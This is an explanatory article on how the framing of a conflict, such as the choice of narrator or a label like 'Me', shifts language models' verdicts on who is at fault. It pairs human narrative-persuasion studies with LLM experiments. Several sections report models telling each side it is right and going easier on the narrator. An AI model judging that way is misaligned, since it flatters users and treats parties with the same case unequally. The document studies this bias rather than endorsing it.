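# How the way a conflict is told affects language models' judgments of whose interests deserve protection

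## What is role framing, and how is its effect measured?

Role framing means presenting the parties to a conflict as protagonist, antagonist, victim or enforcer without changing the facts. Lawyers and journalists do this, and so do most people when they tell a friend about a quarrel. It matters because people now ask language models who was in the wrong in a dispute, and companies use these models to grade, moderate and decide between parties. A model's verdict is its answer about who is at fault, what should be done or who should be protected. If the verdict depends on how the conflict is told, two people with the same case can get different answers.

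A language model is a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text, without hand-written rules (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). It produces text by continuing whatever comes before it. Developers then put it through preference training, in which people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the developers adjust the language model until its answers score well on that prediction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example of a model's output before such training. Given the start of a sentence about the American president in 2006, the model named George W. Bush and then continued with governors, executive orders and calendar trivia.

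### The ward example

Take an invented case with these fixed facts:

- Visiting on a hospital ward ends at 8 p.m.
- A man arrives at 9:40 p.m., straight from work, to see his mother, who had surgery that morning.
- The night nurse, alone on duty with 18 patients, refuses to let him in and offers him 10 a.m. the next day.
- She leaves the desk to answer a call bell, and he walks past it to his mother's bed.
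- Another patient in the room wakes up.
- Ten minutes later the nurse finds him and tells him to leave. He leaves.

A neutral version adds little to the list:

> Visiting ended at 8 p.m. At 9:40 a man came straight from work to see his mother, who had had surgery that morning. The night nurse, alone on duty with 18 patients, refused to let him in and offered him a visit at 10 a.m. the next day. She left the desk to answer a call bell, and he walked past it to his mother's bed. Another patient in the room woke up. Ten minutes later the nurse found him and told him to leave, and he left.

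From the son's side:

> A man came straight from work to see his mother, who had had surgery that morning. He arrived at 9:40 p.m., but visiting had ended at 8, so the night nurse, alone on duty with 18 patients, barred his way and put him off until 10 a.m. the next day. When she left the desk to answer a call bell, he slipped past it to his mother's bedside. Another patient in the room woke up. He had ten minutes before the nurse caught him and ordered him out, and he left.

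From the nurse's side:

> A nurse was alone on duty with 18 patients when a visitor turned up at 9:40 p.m., long after visiting hours ended at 8. He had come straight from work, and his mother had had surgery that morning. The nurse upheld the limit and offered him 10 a.m. the next day. While she answered a patient's call bell, he sneaked past her desk to his mother's bed. Another patient in the room woke up. Ten minutes later she discovered the intruder and asked him to leave, and he did.

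Nouns assign some of the roles. The person called "her son" in one telling is "a visitor" and then "the intruder" in the other. Order also contributes, since each telling opens with the circumstances that make its protagonist's conduct understandable. But verbs contribute the most. Rashkin, Singh and Choi (2015), in *Connotation Frames*, collected crowd workers' readings of 1,000 common verbs and found that a verb regularly implies a view of its subject and object. "Violated" makes its subject an antagonist and its object a victim. "Upheld" implies that the writer approves of the thing upheld and considers it valuable, so a writer who uses "upheld the limit" expresses approval of the rule before any argument for it is given.

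Research on news stories often uses just three roles: hero, villain and victim. *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse* (2025) adds that a story also focuses on one of these roles, so the same cast can produce a heroic, blaming or victimizing frame. The son's telling above focuses on a victim. A version that focused on the nurse's refusal would have a blaming frame, though both people would keep the same roles. An enforcer such as the nurse has no fixed role among the three, and can be the villain in one telling and the hero in another.

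Keeping the facts fixed between tellings is hard. "Ordered him out" and "asked him to leave" arguably describe different facts, since an order and a request are different acts. If the nurse's version had said that he *woke* another patient, it would have presented two events that merely happened at the same time as cause and effect.

### Five things that framing can change

The two partisan tellings differ in several ways, so if a model judged them differently, a researcher couldn't tell which difference was responsible. Researchers use "framing" for at least five kinds of change.

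The narrator of a conflict can be any of the parties, and the account often uses that party's own voice. The son could write "I came straight from work", or the nurse "I was alone with 18 patients". An account can also make a character more sympathetic, for instance by putting the mother's surgery in the opening sentence. It can change a party's standing, since "the nurse in charge of the ward" and "a nurse on the night shift" can describe the same woman but give her different weight. Emotional tone, the amount of feeling in the wording, can vary too. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, isolated tone by adding emotional framing to rule-governed decisions in healthcare, finance and education, and found a negligible effect.

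All four of these can either keep the facts the same or change them. Saying that the son's father recently died would make the son more sympathetic by adding a fact, and replacing the son with the hospital's director would change the character's standing by changing one.

The fifth kind is a change in the facts. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) varies dilemmas by bringing out good consequences, adding emotional detail, or making the person in need someone close to the decision-maker. If the patient is the visitor's mother in one version and his neighbour in the other, the model may change its verdict because of a difference that matters. Leaving facts out also belongs to this kind. *Semantic-based Unsupervised Framing Analysis (SUFA)* (2025) separates equivalency framing, which rewords the same content, from emphasis framing, which highlights some information and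 omits other information. A son's account that left out the 18 patients would be emphasis framing, and the model would be judging a different case.

### How an experiment isolates one of them

The basic method is to compare matched versions of a text, which share every material fact and differ in one respect. The conflicts often come from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask strangers to judge them. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) used a language model to rewrite such posts from the first person into the third, with the instruction "Keep every material fact. Do not add facts." It then used another prompt to compare the answers to the two versions only on whether they assign fault for the act in question the same way. Differences in tone, length or extra advice do not count, and in case of doubt the answers count as the same.

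In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) produced eleven altered versions of each of 2,939 forum posts. Because a model can get details wrong when it rewrites a story, two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites. Both found the core conflict intact in all 100, and 94% passed all five checks. The model that wrote the rewrites did not judge them, because a model may favour its own prose.

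The experimenter also needs a neutral baseline, and preferably a plain paraphrase as well, because any rewording will change some verdicts. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave three small, older models a choice between two options in moral, medical, legal and family dilemmas. Vivid wording changed 17.4% of Llama 3.1 8B's decisions, but plain paraphrase changed 18.5%, so there is no evidence that vividness itself had an effect. Narration that emphasized a particular value, such as care for others or free expression, changed 39.9%, compared with 18.0% for paraphrase.

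That last result is their closest to role framing, but it has two limitations. The value-laden versions always favored the option the model had not chosen at first, so the number measures how far a deliberate push can move a model, not how much its verdicts vary in ordinary use. Some of the rewrites also arguably change more than the wording. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a reader could fairly object that these are two different posts.

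### Flip rate and noise floor

The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change when the presentation changes. With $N$ conflicts, each judged once in a baseline version and once in a framed version,

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{number of conflicts with } y_{\text{base}} \neq y_{\text{frame}}}{N}$$

where $y$ is the verdict. It records a change and is silent on whether the change was a mistake, a separate question that a later section takes up.

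Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so a model can change its verdict when it judges the same text again. The noise floor is the share of verdicts that change this way. An invented example shows why the flip rate should be compared with it. Suppose a model judges the neutral versions of 200 conflicts like the one on the ward twice. The table gives the noise floor and three possible results for the son's telling. Net direction is the number of flips toward the son minus the number toward the nurse, divided by the total number of flips, so it runs from −1 to +1. van Nuenen and Sachdeva use an index of this form for blame.

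| Second judgment (invented numbers) | Toward the son | Toward the nurse | Flip rate | Net direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text again | 8 | 8 | 8% | 0 |
| Son's telling, result A | 18 | 18 | 18% | 0 |
| Son's telling, result B | 32 | 4 | 18% | +0.78 |
| Son's telling, result C | 16 | 0 | 8% | +1 |

Reporting only that "18% of verdicts flipped" would not distinguish result A from result B. In A the retelling changes verdicts but gives the son no net gain, while in B he gains a net 28 cases out of 200. In both results, chance alone would produce about 8 of the 18 percentage points. Result C's flip rate is no higher than the noise floor, but all 16 flips favor the son, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Close cases that used to go either way now all go to him.

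Noise floors differ between models. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report 3.9% for GPT-4.1, 6.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 9.8% for Qwen 2.5 and 13.4% for DeepSeek V3, with 8.3% overall. They found that trivial edits, such as changing the location or adding one irrelevant sentence, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, and they treat these flips as noise.

That comparison slightly favors the models. The floor counts every conflict on which three runs of the unaltered text failed to agree, while the flip rate counts those on which a single verdict on the altered text differs from the majority of those three runs. Random variation is more likely to cause a disagreement among three runs than to make a single new run differ from their majority. This is probably why DeepSeek V3 has a floor of 13.4% but a flip rate of only 8.2% for trivial edits. A floor calculated the same way as the flip rate would be lower, so the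 trivial edits may have had a small real effect. The correction would not affect the larger result, on changes of narrative voice, which is far above either version of the floor.

The flip rate also depends on which conflicts are tested. Across all altered versions in the same experiment, verdicts that nobody was at fault flipped 54.0% of the time, while verdicts that blamed only the other party flipped 8.9% of the time. A test set full of close calls will therefore show a high flip rate for almost any kind of framing, which makes flip rates from different test sets hard to compare.

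### Changes that come from the question

Suppose the son tells his story and asks "Was I in the wrong?", and then the nurse tells hers and asks the same. A model might answer "no" to both because of moral sycophancy, which means telling each side of the same conflict that it is in the right, or because it leans toward the word "no" regardless of how it judges the stories.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, set out to pull such things apart. In a yes/no question the verdict, the answer word and the place of that word in the list of options all arrive together. So he asked about each course of action in opposite ways ("do you approve?" and "do you oppose?"), with "yes" listed first and with "no" listed first, and never changed the story. Call $p_+$ the probability that the model endorses the act when "yes" is the endorsing answer, and $p_-$ the probability when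 "no" is. Then

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

and $z$ estimates the model's actual stance, while $b$ estimates its bias toward the word "yes".

In an invented example, a model judging the nurse's refusal says yes to "do you approve?" 30% of the time and no to "do you oppose?" 90% of the time. The first question alone would make the model seem to condemn her, even though it almost always backs her when asked the second. The formulas give $z = 0.2$, which is weak support, and $b = -0.6$, which is a strong bias against saying yes.

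Huang found biases of that size in a test of ten models on 20 dilemmas, with 1.35 million trials. Every configuration tested had at least one measurable bias of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, had a total bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to +1, of which −0.70 came from the answer word and −0.21 from its position. GPT-5.6-Luna appeared nearly unbiased, with a total of −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B and balanced everything else, the model favoured the affirmative verdict itself by +0.42. Asking the question both ways would not have revealed this bias.

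To address this, he lets the model state its decision in free text and has a second model record which side it took. Recording models from two families agreed on 99.3% of the answers, and the stances they recorded correlated well with separate numerical ratings (median correlation 0.87).

Changing the instructions has similar effects. On unaltered forum posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed 22.8% of verdicts by asking for the explanation before the verdict, and 22.5% by moving the same instructions into the system message, which a model receives before the user's text. Many experiments on stories report effects no larger than these, so a comparison between narrators means little unless the question, the order of the answers and the instructions are identical for each narrator.

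Models' ethical judgments can also change when a statement is negated, a weakness called syntactic framing fragility. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) reports tests of 16 models on 14 dilemmas, including one about a repairman who could rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. The models had to agree or disagree with either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". Disagreeing with the negated sentence counted as support for the robbery. Across the 14 dilemmas, small downloadable models' support for the actions rose from 24% under the plain wording to 77% under the negated one. Support rose from 25% to 34% among American commercial models and fell from 37% to 21% among Chinese ones.

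Much of the jump comes from the answer format. Two trained annotators read a sample of 198 full responses, including responses to negated wordings. The automatic agree/disagree count had scored 102 of these as supporting the action, but the annotators found that 39 of the 102 did not support it. In 25 of those 39, the model's reasoning opposed the action. When the annotators' readings replaced the automatic count, support across all the models was 34% under the plain wording and 26% under the negated one.

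## How do stories change whose side people take?

Psychologists have long studied how stories change people's judgments. Much of their work concerns absorption, the experience of being lost in a book. Absorbed readers tend to finish a story with beliefs that fit it and a better opinion of its main characters, though these effects are modest. The experiment that comes closest to testing whose interests people protect used an interview with a sick child instead of a story, and its effect was large.

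### Getting lost in a story

In 1993 the cognitive psychologist Richard Gerrig compared a reader to a traveler who leaves home, loses touch with some of what is there, and comes back slightly changed. Green and Brock (2000) made the comparison testable in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*. They defined narrative transportation as a state in which attention, imagery and feeling all focus on the events of a story, and proposed several ways it could change a reader's beliefs.

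One possible reason stories persuade is that absorbed readers argue less with them. Green and Brock drew on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's theory that people believe what they read by default and need effort to disbelieve it. Someone who wants to know how the story ends has little reason to make that effort. Imagery could matter too, because picturing an event makes it more like something the reader has lived through, and people form strong attitudes from direct experience. Finally, readers grow attached to characters and give more weight to what a character they like feels or believes.

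People weigh an argument by testing each claim against what they already know, but a reader absorbed in a story may not think of that knowledge at all. Someone caught up in the son's account of the hospital ward might never consider what it is like to be solely responsible for 18 patients, even though the account mentions it.

Green and Brock measured transportation with a questionnaire that readers fill in after the story. Readers rate 15 statements from 1 to 7, so totals run from 15 to 105. The statements cover whether they could easily picture the events, whether the story affected them emotionally, whether their mind wandered (which lowers the score), and how vividly they pictured each of four characters or things in the story. To check that the scale responds to the text, Green and Brock took a story about the murder of a little girl in a shopping mall and rewrote it so that, instead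 of being killed, she gets the giggles from a clown's bubbles. Readers averaged 74 for the murder story and 62 for the rewritten version.

### What absorbed readers thought of the characters

Green and Brock used the murder story, adapted from a bestselling book about how people die, in their first three experiments, with 97, 69 and 274 undergraduates. In it, a student named Joan is at the mall with her little sister Katie when a psychiatric patient stabs Katie to death. Green and Brock split readers at the median by how absorbed they were, then compared the two groups' beliefs and their ratings of how good, pleasant, attractive and responsible the sisters were.

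Readers who were more absorbed rated Katie higher in all three experiments. They also rated Joan higher each time, though the difference was not statistically significant in the first experiment. In the pooled data from all three experiments, they thought stabbings were more common and the world was less just.

More absorbed readers were also more willing to restrict the freedom of psychiatric patients. In the first experiment they scored 96 out of 120 on this measure, against 87 for less absorbed readers. The gap was smaller in the other two experiments, and only the pooled result was statistically reliable. Still, this finding is the most relevant to role framing, because the story casts a patient as the villain but contains no argument about whether patients should be allowed out unsupervised. The most absorbed readers were nonetheless somewhat more willing to restrict psychiatric patients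 in general. Nobody read a version told from the patient's side, so the experiments can't show whether absorption in his story would have had the opposite effect.

They also can't show that absorption caused any of this. A reader who liked Katie for some other reason might have become more absorbed because of it. Green and Brock tested whether prior beliefs made people more absorbed in a separate study of 50 students. Beliefs recorded five to nine weeks earlier did not predict absorption, but absorption did predict how much students' beliefs about psychiatric patients and the justice of the world had changed. That study leaves open whether liking a character comes before or after absorption.

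Their fourth experiment therefore changed absorption directly. The story was about a starving boy and his dog, stranded on drifting ice, who each resist killing the other until a pilot rescues them. Some students read it normally. Others had to look for words too hard for a fourth-grader, which lowered their transportation score from 64 to 59. (The same trick had failed with the murder story. Several students reported that they had tried to hunt for difficult words and got caught up in the story anyway.)

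The table compares this experiment with the third one. "More absorbed" refers to readers above the median for the mall story and to students who read normally for the ice story. The last column divides each difference by the standard deviation of the ratings (their typical spread) to make the two scales comparable.

| Rating | More absorbed | Less absorbed | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
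| Mall story: Katie, the victim | 49.5 | 43.4 | 0.82 |
| Mall story: her older sibling | 41.0 | 37.0 | 0.37 |
| Ice story: the boy | 4.80 | 4.53 | 0.35 |
| Ice story: the dog | 5.42 | 4.95 | 0.49 |
| Ice story: the pilot | 4.77 | 4.62 | 0.17 |
| Ice story: beliefs about loyalty and friendship | 4.86 | 4.65 | 0.34 |

All the differences in the ice story were statistically significant except the one for the pilot, a minor character. The readers' own tastes can't explain the significant differences, because the instructions came from the experimenters.

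Another possible explanation is that people looking for hard words took in less of the story. They missed slightly more questions on a true/false test about it. When Green and Brock adjusted for those test scores, the effects on beliefs and on the boy's rating were no longer significant, although the effect on the dog's rating was. They reply that the test scores were not significantly related to beliefs. They also found that the effect on beliefs remained when they adjusted for a different measure of comprehension, the number of story elements in readers' own lists of thoughts. This is a reasonable answer, but the causal evidence still comes from one experiment with about 165 readers and a five-point change in absorption.

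Some direct evidence also suggests that absorbed readers criticize less. In the second experiment, Green and Brock asked students to go back through the murder story and circle anything that rang false. The more absorbed half circled about 4 passages on average, and the less absorbed half circled more than 10. The causation could also run the other way, since a reader who keeps noticing things that ring false will find it hard to become absorbed.

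Readers were equally absorbed whether the story was labelled fact or fiction, and the label had little or no effect on their beliefs. One group was told that the murder was a physician's dream, and they were just as absorbed. Green and Brock infer that speakers with low credibility could gain from telling a story instead of making an argument. They did not test a narrator with an obvious stake in the outcome, such as the son or the nurse.

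### Taking one character's side

Transportation by itself does not favor any party. A reader absorbed in the ward story could feel present in the room and be equally interested in the son and the nurse. Identification is more one-sided. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) describes it as temporarily taking on a character's perspective and goals. A reader who identifies with the son wants him to reach his mother's bed and is anxious when the nurse comes back.

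Identifying with a character and feeling present in the story often occur together, but experimenters can change them separately. *Evoking and Measuring Identification with Narrative Characters* (van Krieken, Hoeken and Sanders, 2017) describes an experiment in which Tal-Or and Cohen did this. Portraying a character as sympathetic or unsympathetic changed how much the audience identified with the character, while revealing a future event, which creates suspense, changed how present they felt in the story.

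The perspective a story is told from can also change whom readers identify with and their attitudes afterwards. De Graaf, Hoeken and colleagues (2012) found this in *Identification as a Mechanism of Narrative Persuasion*, where 120 people read a story about two characters with opposing goals, told from the perspective of one or the other. A second experiment, with 200 people and a different story, used characters with opposing opinions. This design is the human equivalent of swapping the narrator in a test of a language model.

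The researchers also ran a mediation analysis, which tests how much of an effect disappears after accounting for a suspected intermediate step. Identification with one character in the first experiment, and with both in the second, explained part of the effect of perspective on attitudes. The change in attitudes must come from the perspective, because the researchers decided which one each person read. The evidence for the role of identification is weaker because they did not control how much each person identified, so something else that goes with identification could be responsible.

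Changing a story's perspective can also change which arguments the reader hears. Hoeken and Fikkers (2014), in *Issue-relevant Thinking and Identification as Mechanisms of Narrative Persuasion*, kept the arguments the same. Their 138 participants read about a student who argues with a friend about raising college tuition, in two versions that differed only in which side the main character took. Hoeken (2017) reports in *Narrative impact* that readers' attitudes followed the main character's. The readers were students, and they identified more with him than with the friend even when he favored the increase.

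The same experiment raises doubt about the claim that absorbed readers stop arguing. About half of the participants had thoughts for or against the increase while reading, and this was unrelated to how involved they felt. Those thoughts influenced their attitudes, though less than the main character's position did. So people can apparently reason about an issue and side with the main character at the same time. The arguments in the lunch debate were explicit, however, and a story that only implies its conclusion might give readers less to argue with.

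The experiments closest to the ward example set a professional against someone with a grievance. Hoeken, Kolthoff and Sanders (2016), in *Story Perspective and Character Similarity as Drivers of Identification of Narrative Persuasion*, wrote one story about a lawyer defending a murderer and the victim's widow, and another about a family doctor in conflict with an elderly patient's son. Each story had 120 readers, half of whom were studying for the professional's occupation. Law students identified more with the lawyer than with the widow, but this reversed when the widow told the story. Medical students reacted to the doctor and the son in much the same way. Across both stories, perspective changed readers' attitudes by changing whom they identified with, except among those who already felt very similar to the professional's opponent. Readers' prior loyalties therefore limit the effect of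 the choice of narrator, but sharing a profession with one of the parties is not enough to cancel it.

A change of perspective does not always produce more empathy. van Lissa, Caracciolo and colleagues tested 76 Dutch high-school students on a story with a complex and possibly unreliable character. The narrative perspective did not affect the students' empathy for the character, but they trusted the character more when the story was in the third person. The researchers suggest that an outside narrator lends authority to the character's view of events. If so, readers could trust the son less when they read "I came straight from work" than when they read "he came straight from work", even though the first version puts them in his place.

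### Liking a character and excusing what the character does

A reader can also side with a character without taking on that character's viewpoint. Dolf Zillmann developed affective disposition theory to explain why people enjoy drama. According to the theory, audiences continually judge what characters do, come to like the ones they approve of, and then hope that those characters succeed and that the ones they dislike get what they deserve.

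In that version, moral judgment comes first and liking follows. Arthur Raney argued in 2004 that liking can also come first. Audiences know how stories work and often pick out the hero from early cues, before the character has done anything to earn their approval. They then interpret the hero's later conduct generously so that they can keep liking the hero. As van Krieken and colleagues summarize Raney, approving of a character's ideas and actions makes audiences more likely to share the character's goals and to see the actions needed to reach them as justified.

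This would explain why the way a story is told can change readers' verdicts even when no facts are hidden. The son walks past the nurse's desk in every version of the ward story. A reader who already likes him can blame a hard day and a sick mother, while a reader who first met him as an intruder can blame his character. Van Peer and Pander Maat found that readers usually explained a character's selfish acts by the situation when they sympathized with the character, and by the character's disposition when they did not.

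The order in which readers learn things should then matter a good deal for role framing. Zillmann's version predicts that a sympathetic opening does little for a character who later behaves badly, because audiences keep judging. Raney's predicts that the opening affects how audiences judge everything after it. Both can hold over a novel, where readers have time to change their minds about the hero, but a paragraph about a hospital ward leaves much less room for that.

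### The child on the waiting list

The story experiments measured opinions and ratings, whereas Daniel Batson and colleagues (1995) gave participants something to allocate. They studied empathic concern, which the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) defines as emotion felt for someone in need and focused on that person, such as sympathy, compassion or tenderness. Batson thinks empathic concern produces a real wish to help that person, and the 1995 experiments tested whether this wish can override fairness to others.

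In one experiment, participants listened to an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was on a charity's waiting list for help. The experimenters told some participants to stay objective and others to imagine how Sheri felt. They then offered everyone the chance to move her into the group that would get help immediately, ahead of children with a stronger claim. Of the participants told to imagine her feelings, 73% moved her, compared with 33% of those told to stay objective.

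Everyone heard the same interview, so the facts stayed fixed, as they should in a test of role framing. What changed, though, was how people listened. The experiment shows that sympathy for one party can more than double the rate at which people favor her over others with a better claim. It does not show that a sympathetic wording would produce that much sympathy. A third of the objective listeners moved her as well, and since every participant heard Sheri and none heard from the other children, some of that may be an effect of hearing only one side. (The identifiable victim effect, in which one described person receives more than equally needy people who appear only as numbers, is a close relative.)

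The other experiment put participants in the role of a supervisor who had to assign one worker to a task with good consequences and another to a task with bad ones. Some participants read a message in which one of the workers described a personal trouble. Those whom the experimenters had led to feel empathy for that worker were more likely to give them the better task. Afterwards, the participants who had done this agreed with everyone else that favoring one worker was less fair and less moral than using an impartial method.

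So empathy changed what participants did but not what they thought was fair. If the experimenters had asked only which method was fair, they would have concluded that empathy has no effect. This matters for any test of whose side a judge takes, because the same person can give different answers to "who has the better claim?" and "whom will you help?"

Part of the gap may arise because people who are told to imagine a child's feelings guess that the experimenter wants them to help her. This explanation fits less well with the supervisors' admission that what they had done was unfair, since someone who only wanted to please the experimenter could easily have presented the choice as the right one.

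### How large the effects are, and how far to trust them

Braddock and Dillard (2016) conducted a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, to measure how much stories change people's views, whether or not people become absorbed in them. They found correlations between exposure to a story and agreement with it of .17 for beliefs, .19 for attitudes, .17 for intentions and .23 for behavior. These correspond to differences of about 0.35 to 0.47 standard deviations between people who encountered the story and people who did not. Green and Brock's ice story had an effect within that range, about 0.42, compared with reading no story or an unrelated one. With an effect of 0.35, a randomly chosen reader would agree with the story more than a randomly chosen non-reader about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the story had no effect.

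van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues (2014), in *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model*, collected 132 effect sizes from 76 articles to test a model of what causes transportation, or absorption in a story, and what follows from it, including changes in feelings, beliefs, attitudes and intentions. Their model extends Green and Brock's 2002 model, which set out the conditions under which a story transports people. An association with transportation does not measure the effect of a story, so even a strong one would not mean that telling the ward conflict from the son's side changes many minds.

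Such associations are hard to interpret because of how transportation is measured. Van Laer and colleagues define transportation partly as empathy with the story's characters, so a finding that transported people feel for the characters partly follows from the definition. The original questionnaire also includes the statement that the events in the narrative have changed the reader's life, which is close to the outcome researchers want to predict. Rival scales overlap heavily too. Green and Appel report correlations of .73 to .86 between the transportation scale and a measure of "narrative engagement", and they cite a review of 23 questionnaires on absorption and related states, with 484 items in total.

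Researchers have tried to replace questionnaires with recordings of heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity. Green and Appel urge caution because a brain region that is active during absorption in a story is usually active during many other things too. They prefer to combine such recordings with self-report questionnaires.

Later work has also changed Gerrig's theory that transported readers lose access to part of the real world. When Tchernev and colleagues asked people to report their attention continuously during a narrative, those who were more transported also thought more about themselves and the real world. Green and Appel now describe transportation as a process in which attention rises and falls and readers draw on their own memories. This makes it harder to argue that absorbed readers accept a story because they lose access to facts that contradict it. They may accept it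 because the memories it calls up tend to agree with it.

Publication bias is another concern, because experiments that find no effect are less likely to reach a journal, which inflates averages of published results. Van Laer and colleagues reduced this problem by including unpublished work, but they could only include what they found.

The best evidence that the way a story is told changes attitudes comes from experiments in which researchers assigned the perspective or the reading instructions. The evidence for how this happens, whether through imagery, identification or a lack of counter-arguing, is mostly correlational.

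### What kind of reader the theory assumes

In transportation theory, readers have limited attention, so concentrating on a story leaves them less for criticizing it. They form mental images that resemble experience closely enough to shape attitudes as experience does. They have feelings about the characters, enjoy the story and would rather not interrupt it to check a fact. Identification also requires readers to have goals of their own that they can set aside for a while, and disposition theory requires them to be able to like someone. Batson explains the waiting-list result as a concern for Sheri competing with a wish to be fair.

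In the tuition experiment, opinions followed the protagonist even though the arguments were the same. Anything that gives extra weight to the position of whoever is at the center of a text would produce that result, with or without images and feelings. People almost certainly have these images and feelings, and language models may or may not have anything comparable. Even without them, a model could change its verdict when the narrator changes.

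## Does the verdict follow whoever tells the story?

The verdict often follows the narrator, though how much depends heavily on the model and on how researchers ask the question. In a narrator swap, researchers give a model the same conflict told by a different party, much as de Graaf, Hoeken and colleagues did with human readers. Some change a single word, while others rewrite the whole account.

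### One speaker becomes "Me"

In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, Farzi, Dietz and Carton used arguments between Wikipedia editors from a collection in which crowd workers had marked personal attacks. They kept only conversations with exactly one attack, in the last message, so each had one known attacker. They then replaced one speaker's username with "Me", both in front of that person's messages and in the list of possible answers, and left the text of the messages unchanged.

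In one example, an editor complains about remarks on his talk page. The other editor calls himself an impartial observer, and the first tells him not to come around "saying stupid shit". A model's input might label this attack with the first editor's username or with "Me".

Each version came with one of three questions. The detection question asked whether the conversation ended in a personal attack, the identification question asked who made it, and the blame question asked whose behavior was more problematic. The data contain no correct answer to the blame question, since the person who makes the attack has not necessarily behaved worst, so Farzi and colleagues counted how often models picked the attacker. That is enough to test for an effect of the narrator, because a model that ignores the narrator's label will pick the attacker equally often whichever name is used.

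They also ran every version without the final message, so the models had to guess from the build-up. The table gives the percentage of answers that detected the attack or picked the attacker, across three small, downloadable models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini.

| Question | Final message | Usernames only | Attacker is "Me" | Another speaker is "Me" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
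| Was there an attack? | Visible | 75.8 | 75.0 | 76.3 |
| Who made it? | Visible | 78.5 | 72.0 | 78.5 |
| Who behaved worse? | Visible | 66.7 | 58.5 | 70.5 |
| Was there an attack? | Hidden | 29.7 | 29.9 | 29.4 |
| Who made it? | Hidden | 46.3 | 40.0 | 48.5 |
| Who behaved worse? | Hidden | 48.2 | 38.3 | 54.8 |

When the attack was fully visible, calling the attacker "Me" lowered blame on that person by about 8 percentage points but barely changed how often the models detected the attack. Even among conversations where a model detected the attack, blame on the attacker fell from 67.7% to 57.7%. When the attack was hidden, the models blamed an attacker called "Me" 38.3% of the time, close to the 36.1% expected from picking a speaker at random.

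Two of the four models account for most of this. Blame on the attacker fell from 62.4% to 42.8% for Llama and from 63.4% to 45.2% for Qwen. It fell only from 59.9% to 56.8% for Mistral and from 77.9% to 75.8% for GPT-4.1-mini, and the margins of error overlap for both. Llama's drop was even larger on the factual question of who the attacker was. Although the attack was in the text, Llama named the right attacker 76.2% of the time when everyone had a username and 52.1% of the time when the attacker was "Me".

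Farzi and colleagues also report that 26.8% of the judgments that had blamed the attacker in the neutral version changed when the attacker became "Me". With the attack hidden, 40.6% changed. These figures include random variation. On the detection question with the attack hidden, 17.1% of the "yes" answers turned into "no" even though the label made no difference on average. The averages in the table are a safer guide, because random changes in opposite directions cancel out.

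### Avoiding the answer "Me"

The models also picked the attacker more often when some other speaker was "Me", which might look like better judgment. Much of that gain comes from elimination. Suppose a model has no idea who made the attack and guesses among $n$ speakers, so that it is right $1/n$ of the time. If it never picks "Me", and "Me" is innocent, it now guesses among $n-1$ speakers, and its accuracy rises by

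$$\frac{1}{n-1} - \frac{1}{n} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}$$

That is 50 percentage points with two speakers but only about 3 with six. Real models know something about the conversation and avoid "Me" only some of the time, so their gains are smaller, but they shrink in the same way. On the identification question with the attack hidden, the gain fell from 16.2 points with two speakers to 1.1 with six. With the attack visible, it fell from 13.1 points to −0.7. (The table shows no overall gain on that question when the attack is visible, perhaps because conversations with many speakers are harder and also supply more of the versions with an innocent "Me".)

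So the gain is poor evidence of better judgment, and favoring the narrator would produce the same gain. A model that avoids blaming "Me" clears a narrator who is at fault and, in a two-person argument, blames the other person by default.

A tendency to avoid the word "Me" would also produce this result. Taken literally, the answer "Me" names the model itself, so a model might avoid it however it judges the dispute, just as the models in Huang's experiment avoided "yes". The detection question, where the label had almost no effect, is the only one of the three without "Me" among its answers. Farzi and colleagues conclude that the narrator matters more for subjective judgments than for factual ones. They may be right, but their design can't distinguish that from a tendency to avoid one answer. Letting models answer "the first speaker" or "the second speaker" would help.

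### Telling the model which person it is

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, kept each story the same and changed the perspective from which models judged it. They used 131 relationship disputes from the "Am I the Asshole?" forum, chosen because human annotators disagreed about them. Models rated each dispute from 1 (the narrator is to blame) to 5 (the others are to blame). They judged as outsiders in one condition, and in the other two were instructed to imagine being either the narrator or the person opposed to the narrator. The scores below are averages over 100 invented personas, which varied in traits such as age, country and politics.

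| The model's position | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the dispute | 2.72 | 2.71 |
| As the narrator | 3.30 | 3.83 |
| As the narrator's opponent | 1.82 | 2.28 |

Both models blamed the opposing side in either role. The gap between the two roles was large, about 1.5 points on a scale that spans 4, even though the opponent had only the narrator's account to rely on.

It is less clear whether this is a bias. Telling a model to imagine being someone arguably means telling it to see things that person's way, so a model that did so was following instructions. The scores are also somewhat fragile. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the two actions being judged, Maverick's score as an outside judge rose from 2.71 to 3.05, nearly as large a change as when the model took the opponent's role.

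The first row of the table shows that models don't always side with the narrator. Liu and colleagues selected these disputes because the annotators' average score was exactly 3. GPT-4o and Maverick scored below 3, so as outside judges they leaned slightly against the person telling the story. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also leaned against the narrator, and only Qwen3, the fourth model in the study, tended to blame the other people involved.

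### Both sides ask whether they were wrong

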